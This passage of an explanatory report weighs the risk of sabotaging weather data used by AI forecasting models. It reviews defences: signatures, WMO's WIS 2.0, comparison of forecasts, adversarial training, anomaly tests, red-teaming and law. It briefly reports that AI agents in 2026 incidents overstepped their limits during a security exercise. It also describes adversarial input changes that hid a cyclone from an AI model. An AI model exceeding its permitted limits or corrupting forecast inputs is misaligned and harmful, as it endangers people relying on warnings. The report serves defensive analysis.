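In July 2026, *The risk of weather data sabotage is rising* described research that combines weather-station data and other geographic information with language models and agents to support autonomous, real-time decisions during storms and other extreme events. The paper says this should improve accuracy, efficiency and speed, but warns that removing people from the process introduces "a vast range of new risks". It doesn't name a weather service that lets an agent issue warnings alone, so its concern is about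 where the research is heading.

Their premise has good support. People noticed the strange temperatures in Paris and, at ECMWF, the Indian balloon's wrong position. People also stopped the most serious attempt in the AISI incident. A fully automatic chain would probably have missed at least some of these problems unless it had better checks. But human review is far from reliable. In Colorado and Kansas, weather service staff saw the damaged gauges and still looked for a technical fault.

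### How near is the threat?

In February 2026, Mahendran and colleagues knew of no real attack on an AI weather model. They described a worst case in which a hostile state tampers with satellite data and an extreme event goes undetected, but called it very unlikely. They also thought an attacker would need substantial expertise. That view may be somewhat out of date, because their paper came out before Mythos Preview and the incidents of July, and an AI could now supply part of that expertise. But no attack on an AI weather model has come to light since the paper came out.

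The absence of known cases is only moderate evidence that none have occurred, because small coordinated changes might pass the present checks. But a false forecast with serious consequences would be hard to hide, because forecasters would want to know why, for example, a predicted hurricane never arrived. An investigation like ECMWF's into its poor forecasts of June 2008 might uncover the false observations. This is also an inference, and it depends on the centre having kept the original data.

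The variety of independent data sources is a stronger objection, at least in regions with many instruments, because it holds no matter how skilled the attacker is. More capable AI could make each breach easier, but the attacker would still need the same number of breaches.

The case for a nearer threat depends mostly on how quickly AI is changing. AISI expects that the behaviour it saw could become more common as models become more capable and accessible, although it saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The models it tested also ran without the filters that normally protect the public versions.

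The threat is more plausible when a person directs the AI. Bets, crop insurance and energy trading already give people a motive to tamper, and the necessary computer skills are becoming easier to acquire. The July article also raises the possibility that traders could bias renewable energy forecasts to move electricity prices, or that a state could trigger a false warning or suppress a real one. These scenarios are conjectures, and the article does not claim that they would require AI.

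An AI corrupting weather data in pursuit of an unintended aim is a more remote possibility. The agents in the 2026 incidents overstepped their limits while trying to complete a security exercise, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that any of them had an aim involving forecasts.

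## Which further protections are in use or proposed, and what do they cost?

Beyond routine quality control, weather services can secure observations before they reach the forecasting centre, or make the forecasting system less vulnerable to corrupted data. Mahendran and colleagues consider securing the data more promising, because they think an attacker could evade monitoring and that training a model to resist attacks might reduce its accuracy too much. Their reasoning is convincing for data on computers, but encryption and access controls don't protect against someone heating a thermometer.

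### Locks and alarms at the instrument

Fences and locks make an instrument harder to reach, and a tamper alarm signals when someone opens the instrument's housing or disconnects it. In Kansas, a crew on a routine visit found a disabled rain gauge about six months after the prosecuted scheme began. An alarm might have exposed the scheme sooner, but it probably wouldn't have detected a cover placed over a gauge. Locks also do little to stop officials who have the keys, as in Xi'an.

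Protecting every station with alarms would be expensive, because someone would have to maintain each alarm and respond when a storm or an animal set it off. The instruments also have to stay exposed to the weather, so a service can't lock them in a building.

Reducing the reward for tampering may be cheaper. Public measures since the Paris case came to light in April 2026 have mostly targeted the betting. Polymarket switched to another airport and France blocked Polymarket's site, but neither step makes a sensor harder to tamper with. If the contracts used the median of several stations, a cheat would have to tamper with more than one of them.

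### What a signature proves

A digital signature protects a reading after it leaves the sensor. The station's computer holds a secret number, the private key, and the forecasting centre has a corresponding public key. The station calculates the signature from the message and the private key, and the centre uses the public key to check that the signature matches the message. If someone changes 17 °C to 22 °C on the way, the check fails, and they can't make a new signature that passes unless they have the private key.

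A valid signature therefore shows that the message came from someone with the key and hasn't changed since, but not that the reported value is correct. If someone warms a thermometer until it reads 22 °C, the station signs that value and the signature is valid. The same goes for an aircraft that reports a spoofed position, or a rain gauge that reads zero under a cover. Someone who takes over the computer that holds the key can sign any message.

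The protection also depends on where the signing happens. If a national weather service signs the readings after collecting them, the signature doesn't protect them on their way from the station. Signing at the station protects them on the way, but the service then has to install, protect and replace keys on thousands of devices, some of which are probably too old to compute signatures.

Processing centres have good reasons to change satellite measurements, such as calibration. Any change invalidates the original signature, so the centre has to sign the result, and users have to trust its processing. A signature from EUMETSAT would have been valid the whole time its AMSR2 data contained the wrong viewing angle.

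Signatures would still narrow an investigation. If a false reading carries a valid signature from the station, investigators can start with the station and its key instead of searching every computer the message passed through.

### Security in WIS 2.0

WIS 2.0, WMO's new information system, is gradually replacing the Global Telecommunication System, which dates from 1971. Its operational phase began in January 2025 (King, 2025, *WMO launches WIS 2.0 to transform Earth system data sharing*). A national weather service puts each new observation on a web server and sends a short notification with a link. Computers called Global Brokers pass on the notification, and Global Caches keep copies of the most important data for at least 24 hours.

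WMO's guide to the system (2025) recommends the public internet over private networks because the technology is widely available and well understood. Using the public internet makes it more important to verify who sent a message, but the published rules leave much of this verification to the participating centres. The chapter on security only refers readers to older guidance.

The system's manual is stricter in principle. Before designating a centre, WMO has to evaluate whether the centre's data "fully satisfy the requirements for security, authenticity, and reliability". After that, each publisher manages the quality of its own data. Global Brokers must hold back a malformed notification if it would disrupt the system, and must alert the centre that sent it. This check does not detect a false temperature in a correctly formatted message.

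The notification format has a field for a checksum, a short code calculated from the data. If the data change by accident during a download, the code no longer matches. WMO's *WIS2 key concepts*, a training document, shows one in a message from a Brazilian station. Unlike a signature, a checksum doesn't prove who sent the data, because anyone can calculate one without a secret key. A March 2024 draft of WMO's *WIS2 Notification Message* made the checksum optional and stated that no security considerations had been made for the standard. WMO's Executive Council had approved the format by June 2024, according to WMO's *WIS2 Notification Message Format (WNM)*.

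WIS 2.0 also supports passwords and access keys, which WMO describes as a way to restrict who can download certain data. They protect the owner's conditions of use but don't check whether a measurement is true.

Delivery deadlines limit which other protections the system could use. WMO wants hazard warnings to reach the whole world within two minutes and other operational data within 15 minutes. A computer can verify a signature in a fraction of a second, so signatures would easily meet these deadlines, but having a person telephone a station would take too long.

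A draft resolution in WMO's *WIS IT Security Incident Management Process* (2018) warned that cyber incidents could damage the integrity of shared data, and noted that the existing security guide didn't explain how to manage them. There is now a common response process, but WMO's *Part VI. Information Management* says centres "should" take part as far as national rules permit, so a government can still choose not to disclose an intrusion.

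WMO's infrastructure commission may make more changes at its meeting on 23–27 November 2026. The agenda in *Notification of the fourth session* (Saulo, 2026) includes amendments to the WIS manual and a "first-mile data exchange standard and certification". The first mile is presumably the link between an instrument and its weather service, where signatures would add the most. The agenda gives only titles, so it doesn't show whether the standard covers signatures. WMO's *Regulatory and Guidance Material related to EWS* also appears to schedule an update of the security guide for the same meeting.

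### Comparing forecasts

A weather service that relies on an AI model could run a physics-based model only when the AI predicts extreme weather. This would save a lot of computing, since Imgrund and colleagues report that the latest AI models produce a forecast in under ten minutes on a single computer, while physics-based models typically need a supercomputer. The physics-based forecast could expose an invented hurricane. But if an attacker hid a real one, as the researchers did with Cyclone Amphan, the AI forecast would look calm and the service wouldn't run the physics-based model.

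This objection is decisive against a check that only a predicted extreme can trigger. It is much weaker if a centre compares its AI and physics-based forecasts every day, because a storm missing from the AI forecast could still appear in the physics-based one. ECMWF already runs both kinds of model daily, so it would mainly need extra staff time to compare them. A service that gave up its physics-based model to save money could no longer make this comparison.

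Imgrund and colleagues don't consider parallel forecasts an adequate long-term defence either, because a disagreement between them can't prove tampering. It can still give staff a reason to recheck the observations. The larger weakness is that both models start from the same analysis, so if a false analysis skews both forecasts in the same way, no disagreement will appear.

Running several AI models is cheaper. Mahendran and colleagues suggest that a small change that misleads one model might not mislead all of them, and that there may be no change within the normal noise that would. A wide spread between the forecasts would also give users a reason to trust them less.

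This works only if the models differ enough. Running one model repeatedly is not enough, since the attack on GenCast shifted the median of five runs. Some input changes computed for GenCast also worked on GraphCast, despite its different design. Both models were trained on ERA5, and shared training data may give models shared weaknesses.

### Training a model on altered inputs

Developers of image-recognition systems can defend them by adding altered examples to the training data. If a printed T-shirt stops a system from recognising a person, they add correctly labelled pictures of people in such T-shirts, and the system learns to ignore the print. This works because the print doesn't change the correct answer.

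In weather, a slightly different starting state can lead to a different storm several days later, so the correct forecast may change too. Mahendran and colleagues point out that a good model should reproduce this sensitivity. Training a model to give the same forecast after every small change teaches it that the atmosphere is less sensitive than it is. The model's forecasts may then be smoother and less confident, which is a serious drawback for predicting extremes.

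They therefore recommend such training only for specific weaknesses, where a small change to the input has a large effect on the forecast when it should not. Finding these cases requires an independent estimate of what the atmosphere would do. A physics-based model could provide one, but each example would need its own run, which takes a lot of computing.

The search for harmful changes also takes time. Ueyama and colleagues needed 14 seconds per case for GenCast. At that rate, testing a finished model on 1,000 cases would take about four hours. If developers wanted a fresh harmful change for each of a million training examples, the search alone would take around 160 days on the same hardware. Dividing the work among many machines would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation.

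Imgrund and colleagues think that full training of this kind is probably too expensive, or would make the forecasts worse than those of traditional systems. They recommend that developers at least test new models against known attacks and consider robustness alongside accuracy. An attacker would need to make larger changes to mislead a more robust model, and larger changes are easier to detect, though the model would not stop every attack. Testing seems the best value of the model-based defences because it costs much less than training.

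### Looking for unusual inputs

A centre can also test whether the data entering a model look statistically typical. Mahendran and colleagues mention two standard measures. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two data sets. The Wasserstein distance measures how far, on average, the values in one set would have to move to match the other.

Both measures are good at detecting a broad shift, such as a faulty conversion that makes every temperature 2 °C too high, but poor at detecting the changes used against GenCast. If the typical change is 0.07 °C, it can alter the Wasserstein distance between today's temperatures and a reference set by at most 0.07 °C, and two ordinary days may well differ by that much. In their basic form, the measures also don't account for where each value is located, so swapping the temperatures of Paris and Cairo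 would not change either one.

Mahendran and colleagues also suggest checking physical plausibility by comparing the whole atmospheric state with earlier states and individual stations with their surroundings. Forecasting centres already do much of this checking on observations. Checking the finished analysis too could reveal odd patterns, such as changes concentrated high in the atmosphere, but would miss patterns that resemble real weather.

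False alarms can create a lot of work even when a test is easy to run. A centre that makes four analyses a day and accepts a 1 percent false-alarm rate will get about 15 false alarms a year from one test. If it tests 20 variables separately, it will get about 290, and staff will have to either investigate each one or start ignoring them.

### Red-teaming

In red-teaming, testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before a real attacker does. Mahendran and colleagues recommend it for AI forecasting because no standard benchmarks exist for corrupted training data or misleading inputs. They draw on the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's classification of attacks.

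A red team could feed deliberately false observations into an isolated copy of a forecasting system, then measure how many pass the centre's checks and how much they change the analysis. This would provide evidence that is now missing. ECMWF has a related plan to train its alarms on simulated tampering.

Such a test needs computing time and people who understand both forecasting and security. It can only cover the attacks the team thinks of, so a good result doesn't prove that the system is safe. The centre also has to decide how much to publish, because a detailed account of what its checks missed would also help an attacker.

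### Using only trusted data

Imgrund and colleagues argue that military and space operations, where safety is critical, should use only trusted and carefully validated observations. In their April 2025 preprint, they also recommended delaying large-scale use of AI models for weather forecasting in general unless the data sources could be fully trusted. ECMWF had put its AI model into operation two months earlier, and NOAA followed in December.

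The researchers accept that using less data may reduce accuracy, and ECMWF's experiments with withheld data indicate how much. Without either all satellite microwave data or all non-satellite data, the centre's AI model lost about six hours of forecast skill at a range of five days. Forecasts have improved by roughly a day per decade over the long run, so that loss equals about two and a half years of progress.

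This is a loose estimate, because no trust policy would remove exactly one type of instrument, and one based on nationality would remove a mixture. A European centre might lose little accuracy by excluding the few Chinese satellites, but it would lose most of its satellites if it trusted only European ones. The number of satellites is a poor guide to their value, so a centre would need to run a separate experiment for each policy.

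Losses are also larger than average in some places, as the dispute over the US military satellites and hurricane forecasts showed. Systems that forecast directly from observations may be affected far more, judging by ECMWF's early tests.

A strict policy on which sources to trust would exclude many privately owned ground stations. A service such as MET Norway would then lose the accuracy it gained by adding them. It could also find it harder to notice errors in its official stations, because nearby private stations help it check them.

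Even then, Imgrund and colleagues acknowledge that a determined attacker might compromise a trusted source. A less drastic option is to keep all the data but protect enough of the instruments to expose false weather data, as grid engineers propose for their meters. This preserves accuracy but requires a centre to decide which instruments to protect.

### Openness against secrecy

The GenCast attack needed the model's parameters, so keeping a future model secret would slow an attacker down. Weather centres also publish how their data assimilation and error detection work, and error statistics show an attacker how large a change a centre would regard as normal. Tools that explain a forecast can help an attacker too, because they show which inputs bring a model close to predicting an extreme event.

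The case for openness is that outsiders find problems that insiders miss. Imgrund and colleagues could find the weakness in GenCast because Google had published the model. They contacted its developers before anyone had reported a real attack, and released their own code so that researchers could test other models. Other weather services can build on open models and check their results. Open station data let hobbyists spot the strange temperatures in Paris. Secrecy would also give little protection against a state or an insider who already had the model, and nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded.

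Whether publishing information helps defenders more than attackers depends on the kind of information. Publishing observations mostly helps defenders, because tampering is easier to notice when more people compare the readings. Publishing a model's parameters helps both attackers and defenders. The case for secrecy is stronger for exact detection limits, though outside researchers then can't check how well the limits work. Mahendran and colleagues describe transparency as a guiding principle of weather forecasting and don't propose giving it up.

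### People, reporting and the law

Human review is already in use, and people have caught problems that automatic checks missed. It takes time, which forecasters often lack. Mahendran and colleagues warn that people under pressure may not be able to interpret an AI system's output properly, and recommend giving them training and enough time to interpret it. A forecaster who sees only the finished map also cannot know that data from one station in another country looked suspicious.

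That information has to be passed along the chain. WMO's guide recommends that centres check incoming data, keep a record of the checks and report any problems to the originator. This is cheap and would help with most faults. If the originator is responsible for the tampering, though, the report alerts the culprit. In Linfen, where a local official had ordered the tampering, the national monitoring centre raised the alarm. Centres should probably also report suspected tampering to a second organisation and to the forecasters who use the data.

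Criminal law covers at least some of this conduct in France, China and the United States, but it works slowly, and the Colorado case took years. The two ranchers had to pay about twice what the group had collected, so the penalty could deter someone who expected to get caught. It would hardly deter a state that falsified data from its own satellites. An AI system acting on an unintended aim might not respond to the threat of punishment at all, so the law would have to target the people who run it.

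Under the EU's AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits and detect anomalies, and its security measures must address manipulated training data and misleading inputs. Mahendran and colleagues conclude that the Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting, because issuing weather warnings is a matter for sovereign states. This is the view of consultants, not a court ruling, and it is less clear how their reasoning would apply to a private forecast that a grid operator buys.

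One proposal is for weather services to adopt similar rules voluntarily, in codes of conduct that cover cybersecurity and human oversight. The same proposal includes outside audits and openness about attempted attacks. A voluntary code is quicker to introduce than a law and can suit the way forecasters work, but no regulator can penalise a service that ignores it.
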